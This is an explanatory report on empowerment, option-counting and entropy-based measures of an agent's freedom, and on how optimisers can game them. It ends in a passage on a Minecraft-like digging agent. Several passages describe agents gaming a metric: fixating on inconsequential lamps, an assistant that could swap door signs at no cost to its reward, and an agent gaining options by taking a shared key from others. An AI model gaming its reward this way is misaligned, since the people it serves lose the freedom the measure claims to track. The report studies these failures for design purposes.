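# Empowerment and option-counting as measures of an agent's freedom, and how they can be gamed

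## What empowerment measures and what gaming it would mean

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it will later observe. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a program moving through a simulated maze. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending signals over noisy lines, and its unit is the bit. An agent has zero bits if its actions make no difference to anything it will sense, and three bits if it can reliably produce any one of eight distinguishable results. Researchers have used empowerment as a drive for artificial agents with no assigned task, as a goal for AI assistants (the assistant tries to raise the empowerment of the person it serves) and as a safety metric for systems that might gain too much control. Each of these uses can involve an optimiser that tries to change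 the measured empowerment, and it may find ways to do so that leave nobody any freer.

### Why measure freedom without knowing the goal

Most methods for building adaptive machines need a utility function, a rule that scores situations by how good they are for the task at hand, and the designer has to write a new one for every task. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, looked for a score that would work across tasks, bodies and environments. They began by noting that money lets a person take up more activities, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and good players of the board game Othello value mobility, the number of moves open to them. In each case, an agent that does not yet know what to do can sensibly move to a position that leaves many options open.

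In *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) make the same point by asking about a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they can decide this without imagining their whole lives with and without it. They would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than imprisoned. The survey explains these preferences in terms of preparedness, since wealth, health and liberty all widen what a person can do next. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites some psychological support for the idea, from experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment.

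Salge and colleagues did not claim to have shown that evolution favours empowerment, or that empowerment makes a good general-purpose drive for machines. They also noted that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a state that offers few options, even if someone wants it to.

### From uncertainty to control

Empowerment measures how well an agent's choice of action shows up in its later sensor readings. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, the companion paper of 2005, gave two reasons why counting the agent's actions is not enough: several actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived outcome controls nothing. Defining empowerment exactly requires three quantities.

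Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. If a sensor reading S′ takes the value s′ with probability p(s′), then

H(S′) = −Σ p(s′) log₂ p(s′)

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, four equally likely places have 2 bits, and a certainty has none.

Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells about another. For an action A and a later reading S′, it is the uncertainty about the reading, less whatever uncertainty remains for someone who knows the action:

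I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets empowerment as a combination of variety and controllability. It is high when many different sensor readings can occur and the agent's action determines which one does. Noise on a part of the sensor that the agent cannot influence adds nothing, because it increases the variety of readings and the uncertainty that remains once the action is known by the same amount.

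Mutual information still depends on how often the agent takes each action. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case. Hold fixed the probabilities p(s′ | a) with which each action produces each reading, try every possible way p(a) of spreading choices over the actions, and keep the largest mutual information. Empowerment is this capacity. For an agent in state s that looks n steps ahead,

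Eₙ(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where A is a whole sequence of n actions and S′ is the sensor reading after the last of them. The number n is the horizon. In the 2005 version the agent fixes the sequence in advance and does not react to anything on the way.

A robot in a room with four doors has four moves, each leading to a different place. If it picks each move a quarter of the time, H(S′) is 2 bits, and H(S′ | A) is zero because the move determines where the robot ends up. No other p(a) makes the difference between them larger, so the robot's empowerment is 2 bits. If the doors are locked, all four moves leave the robot where it was. S′ is then certain in advance whatever the robot picks, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

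Noise gives values in between. Suppose a two-way switch goes to the wrong side 10% of the time. With both commands equally likely, H(S′) is 1 bit. Once the command is known, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The agent's empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. A 10% failure rate removes almost half the capacity because nobody can tell from the result which commands failed. At a 50% failure rate, empowerment is zero. A switch that always goes to the wrong side has a full bit again, because its position still reveals the command.

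### Counting distinguishable outcomes

In a deterministic world each action has exactly one result, so H(S′ | A) is always zero and mutual information reduces to H(S′). Entropy is largest when all the reachable readings are equally likely. The agent can arrange that by choosing one action for each reading and taking them equally often. If N distinguishable readings are within reach,

Eₙ(s) = log₂ N

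Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so it is closely related to the axiomatic rule that ranks sets of options by their size.

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an endless grid that can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 5 cells after one step (2.32 bits), 13 after two and 61 after five (5.93 bits). They then added a box. When the agent could not move the box, the box blocked some paths and lowered five-step empowerment nearby, to 5.86 bits at the lowest. When the agent could push and see the box, five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because each outcome was now a pair of positions, the agent's and the box's, and the agent could reach about 220 such pairs.

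They also removed the box from the agent's sensor input but left it as easy to push as before, and empowerment fell back to 5.93 bits everywhere. Salge and colleagues point out that the agent could produce the same set of world states in both set-ups, and only its ability to tell them apart differed. Empowerment depends on both acting and sensing, so changing only what the agent senses can change it a lot.

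The horizon matters about as much. In a ten-by-ten maze from the same 2005 experiments, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 cells within reach) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). At ten steps, cells with higher empowerment tended to have a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze. At one step, an agent locked in a room with space for a single move each way scores the same as one on an open field. At a hundred steps, the agent can reach every cell in the maze from every other, so all cells score log₂ 100 bits and the measure no longer separates good positions from bad. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) objects that any choice of horizon is arbitrary, and gives an example of two states with equal empowerment at every horizon, although one allows the agent more control over its path.

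### Why exact computation fails at long horizons

With noise there is no shortcut through counting, and someone has to search for the best p(a). The standard tool is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm of 1972. It starts from equal probabilities and works out, for each action, how far its results stand out from the average result of all actions:

d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [ p(s′ | a) / p(s′) ]

Here p(s′) is the overall probability of a reading under the current p(a). One update then shifts probability towards the actions that stand out:

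new p(a) = p(a) × 2^d(a) / Z

Z rescales the results so they add up to one. The average of d(a) under the current p(a) is the running estimate of empowerment, and the procedure repeats until that estimate converges.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If all the actions are equally likely, the mutual information is under a tenth of a bit, as though the agent had almost no choice. One update multiplies the last action's weight by 2^d(a), which is 100, raising it from 0.01 to 1. The weights of the other 99 actions also sum to 1, so Z is 2 and each outcome gets probability one half. The estimate is then exactly 1 bit, the correct value for two distinct choices.

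The search has no false peaks to get stuck on because the problem is concave, and *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) still uses this algorithm, solving a separate problem for each state. The difficulty is the number of action sequences, which for an agent with five actions is 3,125 at five steps and nearly ten million at ten. In the version that Jung and colleagues used, the computation for each update grows with the square of that number, which is already about 95 trillion at ten steps, and the whole calculation has to start again for the next state. They kept to horizons of about three or five. Salge and colleagues describe a workaround that keeps only the most useful short sequences and builds longer ones from them. Instead of computing the exact value, most recent work trains a neural network to estimate something like it.

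### Scoring a state, going there, and using the options

Computing empowerment involves finding the distribution over actions that maximises a score, but that distribution does not describe what the agent actually does. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the maximisation "a device for scoring the state". The robot with four open doors has 2 bits of empowerment even if it stands still all day.

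An agent uses a separate policy (a rule for choosing actions) to move towards high-scoring states. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes an agent that uses imagined action sequences only for internal planning. A standard learning algorithm then treats the resulting scores as rewards and steers the agent to wherever they are highest.

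Using an option can lower an agent's empowerment score. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A robot that maximises empowerment climbs to the top, where every way down is open, and stays there because taking any of them would leave it with fewer options. An agent driven only by empowerment can therefore spend its time collecting options without ever using one.

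For the influence an agent actually exerts there is another quantity, effective empowerment. It is the mutual information between actions and later states under the behaviour in force, with no maximisation. If π stands for that behaviour,

effective empowerment = I_π(A; S′ | s) ≤ Eₙ(s)

The inequality holds because the actual behaviour is one of the candidates in the maximisation. Ji and colleagues credit the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy, who used the term "actualized" empowerment. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a one-step version "on-policy empowerment" and notes that empowerment is a property of the state, the environment and the available actions, so a policy can only approach it or move to states where it is higher.

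The two values can differ greatly. A robot that always leaves by the north door has 2 bits of empowerment and 0 bits of effective empowerment. If it goes north half the time and splits the rest evenly, the effective value is about 1.79 bits. Jung and colleagues computed both values for a small noisy world with a dead end. For the effective value, they assumed the agent chose every action sequence with equal probability. In one state the agent had two real choices. Its empowerment stayed at two effective outcomes for horizons of one to five steps, while the effective value fell from 2 to 1.14 because a growing share of the sequences ended in the dead end.

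Effective empowerment is therefore a poor guide to freedom on its own. Someone who knows where she wants to go and always goes there scores zero, while someone who picks doors by rolling a die scores the full 2 bits. But it is easier to estimate from an agent's behaviour than empowerment itself, and many learning systems whose designers describe them in terms of empowerment actually maximise effective empowerment.

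### What counts as gaming

Here, an option is an outcome the agent could bring about from its current state, whether or not it ever does. An option measure is any number, such as empowerment, meant to measure how many options an agent has or how varied they are. An optimiser games an option measure when it moves the value in the rewarded direction without a matching change in the agent's ability to bring about the outcomes the measure is meant to represent. The optimiser may be the agent, a training algorithm or an evolutionary search, and gaming does not require intent. The rewarded direction is usually up, but a designer who penalises an agent for gaining options rewards a lower value. In that case, an agent games the penalty if its score drops while it keeps its options.

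Suppose the robot with four doors finds a panel of eight switches, each of which lights a small lamp in its view, and can set all eight with one action. The panel offers 256 lamp patterns, or 8 bits, compared with 2 bits at the doors, so a robot that maximises one-step empowerment will stay at the panel. The lamps are an inconsequential feature, which is something an agent can control and observe but that affects nothing it or anyone else cares about. If the designer meant empowerment to measure the robot's ability to get around the building, the robot has gamed the measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can prefer an interface with broad influence over irrelevant features to one through which the person could attain every goal they might hold.

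A defender of the measure can answer that the robot's control over the lamps is real. Klyubin and colleagues accepted this consequence from the start. Their companion paper describes a creature that lives in the dark and can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. Selection for empowerment will preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they are "useful". That result is correct for a measure of perceivable influence. This is a good reply, and it means that we can't tell from the formula alone whether a given change is gaming, because that depends on what the measure was meant to be used for.

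Most people who use empowerment care about how prepared an agent is for future tasks as well as its perceivable influence, but empowerment is less closely tied to preparedness than the corkscrew example suggests. Ji and colleagues prove that in worlds with finitely many states, empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent can adapt to a reward it learns about later, provided that the possible rewards favour no direction over another. This guarantee fails in continuous worlds, where a state can have unlimited empowerment and still allow arbitrarily little adaptation.

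Mutual information also doesn't depend on which action produces which result. If someone swaps the signs on the robot's four doors so that every sign is wrong, each door still leads to a different place and the value stays at 2 bits, but a visitor who trusts the signs always ends up in the wrong place. The switch that always goes the wrong way is the same case with two outcomes. An assistant with empowerment as its only reward would lose no reward by swapping the signs.

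Some changes that look like gaming are real gains in control. A robot that finds the key to a fifth door goes from 2 to 2.32 bits and can now reach a new place, which is a real gain even if it looked for the key only to raise its score. Learning can also bring a real gain. Suppose somebody reverses the wiring of a reliable two-way switch at random each morning. An agent that cannot find out the day's wiring has 0 bits, and one that can check has 1 bit. Checking doesn't change the switch, but it lets the agent turn the light on when it wants to.

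An estimate can also be wrong without anyone exploiting the error. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent computes empowerment from its own model of the world, so a poor model skews the value. Jung and colleagues had their agent learn such a model and chain its one-step predictions together, passing only the average prediction forward each time. This shortcut tends to understate the noise in the final prediction, which would make outcomes look easier to tell apart than they are. They judged the effect negligible over the few steps they used. Such an error becomes gaming when the optimiser heads for particular states because the estimate is too high there. In practice the two are hard to distinguish, since an agent that always goes where the estimate is highest will tend to end up in overestimated states whether or not anything in its design aims at them.

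Finally, an agent can gain options by taking them from someone else. If two people share a building and one takes the only key, the holder can do more, and the holder's score rises too. Salge and colleagues report that Capdepuy found situations resembling zero-sum games, where one agent's empowerment could rise only at another's expense, and others where selfish maximisers all ended up well off. Because the holder really does gain control, taking the key does not game a measure of the holder's own freedom, but it does game a measure that is meant to represent everyone in the building and is calculated from the holder alone. This risk arises whenever an assistant maximises one person's empowerment with other people around.

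## Counting options and measuring their spread: duplicates and noise

The simplest way to measure a person's options is to count them. Another simple way is to measure how widely the person's possible futures spread out. Both measures are easier to state than empowerment, but both can rise when freedom does not. Adding a near-copy of an existing option raises the count, and making the world more random raises the measure of spread.

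### Three axioms that lead to counting

Economists usually judge a menu, the set of options open to a person, by its best option. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, illustrates what this leaves out with the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this standard, Jill is equally well off whether she chooses engineering from many attractive careers or has no other career open to her. Anyone who thinks the other careers give her something extra needs to compare menus by more than what she picks.

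Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, tried to rank menus by freedom alone, without knowing what the person wants. They proposed three axioms:

- Any two menus with a single option each offer the same freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option on its own.
- Adding the same new option to two menus leaves their ranking unchanged, and so does removing an option that both contain.

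They proved that ranking by number of options is the only consistent ranking that satisfies all three. In their abstract, they call this principle "naive".

The proof swaps options one at a time. A car and a bus tie when each is the only option. By the third axiom, adding a train to both menus preserves the tie, so {car, train} ties with {bus, train}. A train and a bicycle also tie when each is the only option, so adding the bus to both menus shows that {bus, train} ties with {bus, bicycle}. So {car, train} ties with {bus, bicycle}, which shares no options with it. Repeating these swaps shows that any two menus of the same size tie.

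The second axiom then covers menus of different sizes. It ranks {car, train} above {car}. Adding the bus to both menus preserves that order, so {car, train, bus} ranks above {car, bus}. Since {car, bus} ranks equally with every other pair, any three options rank above any two. The same steps work for larger menus.

Foster tested how much of this depends on each axiom. If the second axiom requires only that an extra option never reduce freedom, two rankings satisfy the axioms: counting, and a trivial ranking on which all menus tie. If the third axiom is also weakened to cover additions but not removals, the remaining rankings count options up to some cap and ignore any beyond it. Foster concludes that the first axiom drives the result, because even with the other two weakened, a ranking can depend only on the number of options.

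### The blue train

Suppose a town has two transport options, a car-hire office and a red train. If the railway company adds a blue train with the same route, times and fare, the count rises from two to three, just as it would if the town gained an airport. A council could therefore raise the town's score by adding trains that differ only in colour.

The problem comes from the third axiom as well as the first. It may be reasonable to say that a car alone and a blue train alone offer equal freedom. But if we add the red train to both menus, the axiom requires {car, red train} to tie with {blue train, red train}, and most people would say that the first pair offers more choice. The value of an extra option depends on which options are already there. This example violates the part of the axiom about adding options, which Foster treats as uncontroversial.

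People seem to judge freedom by counting options, at least on small menus. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries. Each participant made 15 comparisons between menus of hospitals available to two otherwise identical people, saying which menu gave more freedom, which had the best hospital and which was better overall. They then matched each person's answers to the closest of 23 ranking rules. When judging freedom, a large majority followed rules based on menu size. Rules based on quality were more common when people judged which menu was better overall, although people varied a lot.

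More than 80% of participants at least once preferred a menu that they thought offered more freedom, even though its best hospital was no better than the other menu's. This happened in 48% of the cases where it could have. This is decent evidence that people value options they won't use, but much weaker evidence for counting near-copies as extra options, since someone who thinks three hospitals offer more freedom than two might not count a second entrance to the same hospital.

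### Counting only options that matter

Amartya Sen, the economist whose work started much of this literature, objected that a count ignores what the options are, and that three dreadful options do not give a person as much freedom as three excellent ones. His capability approach evaluates people's real freedom to live in ways they value and have reason to value. A second train that differs only in its paint adds little by this standard, because it is hard to think of a reason to want it that the first train doesn't satisfy.

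Foster describes a version of this idea that can be calculated. Since Jill may not know yet what she will want, it starts with a list of the preference orderings she might turn out to have. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every ordering on the list. The blue train then adds nothing unless some ordering ranks it strictly above everything already available. Only the best option matters if the list has one ordering, but if it includes every logically possible ordering, some will rank the blue train first, and the numerical version of the measure reduces to counting options. Someone therefore still has to decide which preferences are worth listing.

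Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, sets out conditions for freedom of choice to be valuable for its own sake. One is that adding an option does not increase this value if any rational person must prefer the new option less than those already available. This excludes a train that is slower, dirtier and more expensive, but it doesn't clearly exclude the blue train, since a rational person could like blue.

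Measures based on preferences can also be gamed by changing the preferences. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if freedom means not having one's desires frustrated, a person can become freer by wanting less. Foster's measure, for example, scores a menu by counting the options, available or not, that its best item beats or ties with. Suppose there are four careers, and Jill ranks engineering first and teaching second. With all four open to her, she scores 4. If her society closes engineering to women, teaching becomes her best available option, and her score falls to 3. If she then comes to prefer teaching to engineering, her score returns to 4, although engineering is still closed to her.

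This is one reason for the second half of Sen's phrase. Jill may stop wanting to be an engineer and still have reasons to value the career. An evaluator who keeps the engineering-first ordering on the list will still record the closed career as a loss. But the evaluator is then overruling what Jill says she wants.

### Grouping options, weighting them and taking their entropy

In later work, Pattanaik and Xu dealt with similarity directly. They started from a judgement about which options are similar, sorted the options into the fewest possible groups of similar ones, and counted the groups. A car, a red train and a blue train then count as two. But the judgement doesn't allow degrees of similarity, so a bus has to be either similar to a train or as different from it as a glass of wine is.

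Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe allow for degrees. In *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), they give each attribute an option might have a weight, and score a menu by adding up the weights of all the attributes that at least one of its options has:

v(M) = Σ λ(F), summed over every attribute F that some option in M has

Here M is the menu and λ(F) is the weight of attribute F. If "travels by rail" and "travels by road" have a weight of 1 each, and "is red" and "is blue" have 0.05 each, the red train alone scores 1.05. Adding the blue train raises this to only 1.10, because the menu already had rail travel. Adding an unpainted car instead raises it to 2.05. A hundred more blue trains would add nothing. This measure handles duplicates well if the weights are right, but an optimiser that can influence the weights can still get any score.

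Patrick Suppes instead proposed entropy as the measure of freedom in *The Nature and Measurement of Freedom* (1996). Entropy depends on how many options a person has and how likely she is to choose each one. Someone who takes the car half the time and the red train half the time has 1 bit of entropy. Adding terrible options won't raise the score much, because she would almost never choose them.

Near-copies of an option still raise the entropy of actual choices. If a traveller switches to the blue train for half of her red train trips, the probabilities become a half, a quarter and a quarter, and the entropy rises from 1 bit to 1.5 bits, although she travels by rail as often as before. It would stay at 1 bit only if someone had decided before the calculation to treat the two trains as one option. Like effective empowerment, the entropy of actual choices is zero for a person who always chooses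 the same thing.

### The entropy of future paths

All of these measures assume that a person gets what she picks. Foster notes the economist Walter Bossert's objection that Pattanaik and Xu leave no chance of an unwanted option happening by accident. Foster also considers a menu from which an option is drawn at random. Adding a below-average option to that menu makes the person worse off on average. When chance affects what happens, a larger variety of outcomes can mean less control.

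This matters a great deal for the second kind of measure. Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer, in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), proposed that intelligent behaviour could come from a push towards states with many possible futures. Take a physical system in state X and consider all the paths it might follow over the next τ seconds under random disturbances. The entropy S(X, τ) of those paths is high if there are many of them and none is much likelier than the rest. The causal entropic force pushes the system in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest:

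F(X, τ) = T ∇S(X, τ)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction and steepness of the rise, and T sets the strength of the push.

They simulated several simple systems under this force, without specifying any of the following behaviors as a goal. A particle in a box drifted to the middle. A cart with a pole hanging from a hinge swung the pole up and kept it upright. In a puzzle meant to resemble tool use, a large disk could not reach a disk stuck inside a narrow tube. It knocked a smaller disk into the tube, which freed the stuck disk, and the large disk could then push that one around too.

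The last two results look like real gains by this report's standard. A small push can send an upright pole either way, and a freed disk can reach places it couldn't before. But the simulations offered few chances to raise the entropy without gaining control, so they are a weak test of whether the measure can be gamed.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied sharply to Wissner-Gross and Freer in the *New Yorker* in 2013. They thought the pair had solved a handful of toy problems and claimed far too much from them. They also objected to the principle itself, because an ape offered a grape or a piece of cucumber takes the grape rather than holding off to keep both options open, and people who marry give up options on purpose without being unintelligent. This is a good objection to maximising options as a theory of intelligence, but it is less of a problem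 for someone who only wants to measure how many options there are.

The physicist Bert Kappen made a more technical criticism in a comment on the paper the same year. If time moves in steps and each state depends only on the one before, the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the uncertainty added at each step:

H(path) = Σ H(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ)

If the random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, every term in the sum is the same from any starting state, so all states have the same path entropy and the force is zero. A force arises only if the randomness differs from place to place, for instance near a wall that blocks some of the random steps. Taken literally, then, the formula measures how much randomness the system will encounter, not how much the system can do.

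*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) offers a version that avoids this. It generalises empowerment so that the agent can act for some number of steps, wait, and then observe a series of later states. If the agent acts only at the first step, the result is a "kicked" version of the causal entropic force, in which the agent's own push replaces the initial random disturbance. The paper shows that, for small actions, quantities of this kind depend on how sensitive the later states are to what the agent does. An upright pole is very sensitive, and the paper's controller also balanced one without a reward for doing so. Since maximising either entropy or control can balance a pole, success at this task doesn't show which is better to maximise.

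### Occupying paths of actions and states

A newer proposal embraces the randomness. Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz, Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible, and that food and other rewards are only a means of keeping this going. As Kiefer sets it out, an agent in state s tries to maximise

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

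E is the average over possible futures, and the discount γ makes later steps count for less. The first entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's action is, and the second measures how unpredictable the next state is once the action is known. The weights α and β set how much each entropy matters.

An agent like this avoids death because a dead agent has no more actions to vary. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report simulated agents that "dance" with a cart and pole, play something like hide-and-seek, and show a basic form of altruism, all without reward. Kiefer argues that the apparent purpose comes from an unstated survival constraint, because the way the problem divides the world into actions and states already requires an agent to stay alive to collect entropy.

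Empowerment subtracts the second entropy. An agent with positive β gains from an unpredictable world even if it has no influence over what happens. For Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues this needn't be a fault, because they are proposing a theory of what drives behaviour, in which varied experience is the goal. It becomes a fault if someone uses the value to measure how much the agent can bring about.

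### A coin and a switch

An agent can flip a coin with its left or right hand, and the coin is fair either way. It can also turn a lamp on or off with a switch. If the agent uses each hand half the time and each switch position half the time, the coin's result and the lamp's state each have 1 bit of entropy. Measuring only the variety of outcomes therefore doesn't distinguish the coin from the switch, even though the agent controls the lamp and not how the coin lands.

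Mutual information distinguishes the two cases. Knowing the switch position leaves no uncertainty about the lamp, so the agent has 1 − 0 = 1 bit of empowerment. Knowing which hand flipped the coin still leaves one full bit of uncertainty about how it landed, so the agent has 1 − 1 = 0 bits. No other way of choosing between the hands would increase this.

A third device, with two buttons that do nothing, makes the comparison with path occupancy clearer. The table gives each value in bits for a single step, with the agent choosing each action with probability 1/2.

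| Device | Outcome entropy | Empowerment | Path occupancy, α = β = 1 | Path occupancy, α = 1, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Two dead buttons | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, path occupancy ranks the coin above the switch. Setting β to zero removes the reward for the coin's randomness, but then all three devices tie, because the agent gets full credit for varying its actions whether or not they change anything. Kiefer notes that the weights can also be negative. A β of −1 would give the coin 0 bits and the switch 1, as empowerment does, but it would still give the dead buttons 1 bit.

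### The noisy television

Researchers who build curious agents ran into a version of the coin problem called the noisy-television problem. To make an agent explore, they often reward it for finding things it can't yet predict. Random static on a television stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the agent can end up staring at the screen, collecting reward and learning nothing.

An obvious fix is to ignore whatever the agent can't affect. So Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested a harder form in which the agent itself triggers the noise. It controls when the picture changes but not what appears. In two of their grid worlds, the floor changed to new random colours whenever the agent used its "drop" action, which was useless for the task. In a third, a coloured orb changed instead. They did the same with the walls of a maze for a simulated four-legged robot,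 and with the colours of a robot arm in a button puzzle, where pressing the centre button triggered the change.

The agents received no reward for solving the tasks, and the researchers measured how often they reached the goal or how much of the world they covered. In the three grid worlds, five of the seven methods fell to nearly zero successes once the noise was available, including two that reward prediction error and one that rewards the entropy of the states visited. Without noise, the entropy method had about twice as many successes as the researchers' own method in one of these worlds.

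The results from the other two tasks are less clear. In the robot maze, four methods stalled near the start, but three of them had done badly there without noise, so the noise can explain only one collapse. In the button puzzle, the noise did less damage, and one method improved, which Joseph and colleagues could not explain. Their conclusion that count-based and entropy-based methods collapse in all the noisy versions is too strong for these two tasks. The grid worlds still show that an agent rewarded for variety may spend its time producing noise.

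The two methods that held up in the grid worlds both train five models to predict what happens next and reward the agent where the models disagree. When there is something left to learn, the models guess differently. When the outcome is pure chance, they all settle on the same average prediction, and the disagreement goes away. Joseph and colleagues derive their reward from the same kind of subtraction that empowerment uses:

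information gained = H(S) − H(S | model)

S is the path of future states, and the second term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew which model was right. This measure of curiosity therefore excludes noise that no model could predict, much as empowerment excludes noise that no action could control. But a switch that the agent fully understands adds nothing to curiosity, because there is nothing more to learn from it, while it can still add to empowerment, because the agent can use it.

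A television that the agent triggers is a harder case for empowerment than a coin. Suppose the screen shows one of eight pictures, and the agent can either press a button that draws a new one at random or leave the screen alone. An agent that always presses gets 3 bits of outcome entropy, three times what the switch gives. It can't pick the picture, but a changed picture shows that it pressed the button. Its empowerment over one step is about 0.72 bits, which is less than a full bit because one press in eight brings back the same picture. With very many pictures, this approaches 1 bit. If the measure covers a whole sequence of later readings, as the generalised version from Tiomkin and colleagues can, the agent can gain nearly that much again at every step. The subtraction removes the credit for which picture appears but keeps the credit for making the picture change. The agent does have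 that control, but it is inconsequential unless someone cares whether the screen changes.

### Duplicates survive the subtraction

A traveller always gets the train she picks, so the subtracted term, H(S′ | A), is zero. With a car and a red train, she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. Adding a blue train raises this to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and a hundred trains in a hundred colours would raise it to 6.66 bits. Because of the logarithm, each extra train adds less than the one before, but the same is true of new destinations.

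If the traveller is colour-blind and cannot tell the trains apart, she is back to 1 bit. Noise in what she sees can also produce a partial discount. If the platform is so dark that she mistakes the train's colour one time in ten, her empowerment is about 1.29 bits. Better lighting would raise it to 1.58 bits, even though the trains still go to the same place. The discount depends on how easily she can tell the trains apart, when it should depend on whether the difference is useful to her.

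The method that Joseph and colleagues propose needs a separate correction for repetition, on top of the one for noise. It looks at a short imagined path and rewards each step by

rₜ = log( disagreement at step t + noise floor − part already explained by earlier steps )

Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 1 and the noise floor is 0.1. The second step's value inside the logarithm is 1.1 if it tests something unrelated to the first, but only about 0.19 if it repeats the first. Plan2Explore, the older of the two methods that kept working despite the noise, uses only the disagreement, so it gives a repeated step full credit. The new method did better than Plan2Explore in all three noisy grid worlds, and it learned more slowly in the robot maze when the correction for repetition was removed. In a simple tabletop task, however, Plan2Explore covered everything sooner.

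The correction works there because the models define a repeated step as one that would teach the agent what it has already learned. Empowerment has no equivalent definition, and its formula treats any two readings that the agent can reliably tell apart as fully different. Giving the blue train less credit than an airport requires a further judgement about which differences matter, such as Nehring and Puppe's weights or a list of the preferences a traveller might reasonably have.

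## An agent that rebuilds its surroundings to gain options

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, by Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani, describes experiments with a simulated agent that could dig and build, so it could open up new places as well as move to better ones. The agent had no task or reward apart from its estimated empowerment, which treated two outcomes as different only if the agent ended up in different places. It built staircases, bridged a stream of lava and dug itself a shelter. Most of these changes gave it real new options, but one version of the agent got much of its score from places that it never visited and could have visited only once.

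### The block world

The agent lives in a small three-dimensional grid inspired by the computer game *Minecraft*. Each cell is empty or contains earth, the agent or, in the later experiments, lava. The agent can carry one block at a time and has twelve actions. Four move it north, east, south or west. Six act on the neighbouring cells, including the ones above and below, and pick up a block if the agent has none or put its block down if it has one. The other two are doing nothing and destroying the block it carries. An agent that walks into a block climbs onto it, provided the cell above is free. The agent falls when there is nothing beneath it, but earth stays in place, so structures can float.

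On each turn, the agent uses an exact model of the world to work out where each of the twelve actions would lead. It estimates the 15-step empowerment of each resulting state and takes the action with the highest estimate. This rule is greedy because the agent plans only its next action, even though each estimate counts places up to 15 steps away.

From any state there are 12¹⁵ sequences of 15 actions, or about 15 quadrillion. The agent tries 1,000 of them at random and counts the different locations where they end, a shortcut the researchers call sparse sampling. The world is deterministic, so the logarithm of the number of different locations reached by all the sequences would be the agent's exact empowerment, and the logarithm of the sampled count estimates it. Sixty different locations give an estimate of 5.9 bits.

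*Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge and Polani, 2013) had already described a small pilot comparing an agent of this kind, which sampled 10,000 sequences at a time, with one that picked its actions at random. After about 100 steps, the first agent had built something like a staircase, while the random agent had left the ground nearly unchanged, so moving blocks aimlessly does not explain the staircase.

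### Three bodies in the same world

The first 2014 experiment tested one controller in three different bodies. Each agent started in the middle of a world three cells wide, three deep and eight high, standing on five solid levels of earth, and acted for 1,000 turns.

The agent with the standard body, which could climb, usually dug down first and then used the blocks to build stairs to the upper levels. The hole it left also worked as a staircase. In the plotted run, its estimated empowerment rose fairly steadily until about turn 700, after which the agent mostly stayed at the top.

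The second body could not climb, so a single block in its way stopped it. It usually stayed put and hardly changed the world, and its estimate hardly changed either.

The third body could fly, so earth was only an obstacle. It dug down through the middle, destroying the blocks, and its estimated empowerment rose quickly. It often left the corners standing because clearing them would have meant leaving the centre for a small gain.

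The researchers also estimated, turn by turn, how each of the other two bodies would score in the builder's position. In the climber's finished world, the flyer and the non-climber scored lower than the climber. At times the climber happened to build a world that suited the flyer well, but it kept building and the flyer's score fell again. Both of the other bodies scored poorly in the world the flyer had cleared out. The non-climber did badly in every world, and scored below the other two even in the one it had left almost untouched.

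These results come from typical runs rather than averages over many repetitions, so they are better evidence for the kinds of structure each body produces than for the size of the gains.

### Crossing lava and surviving it

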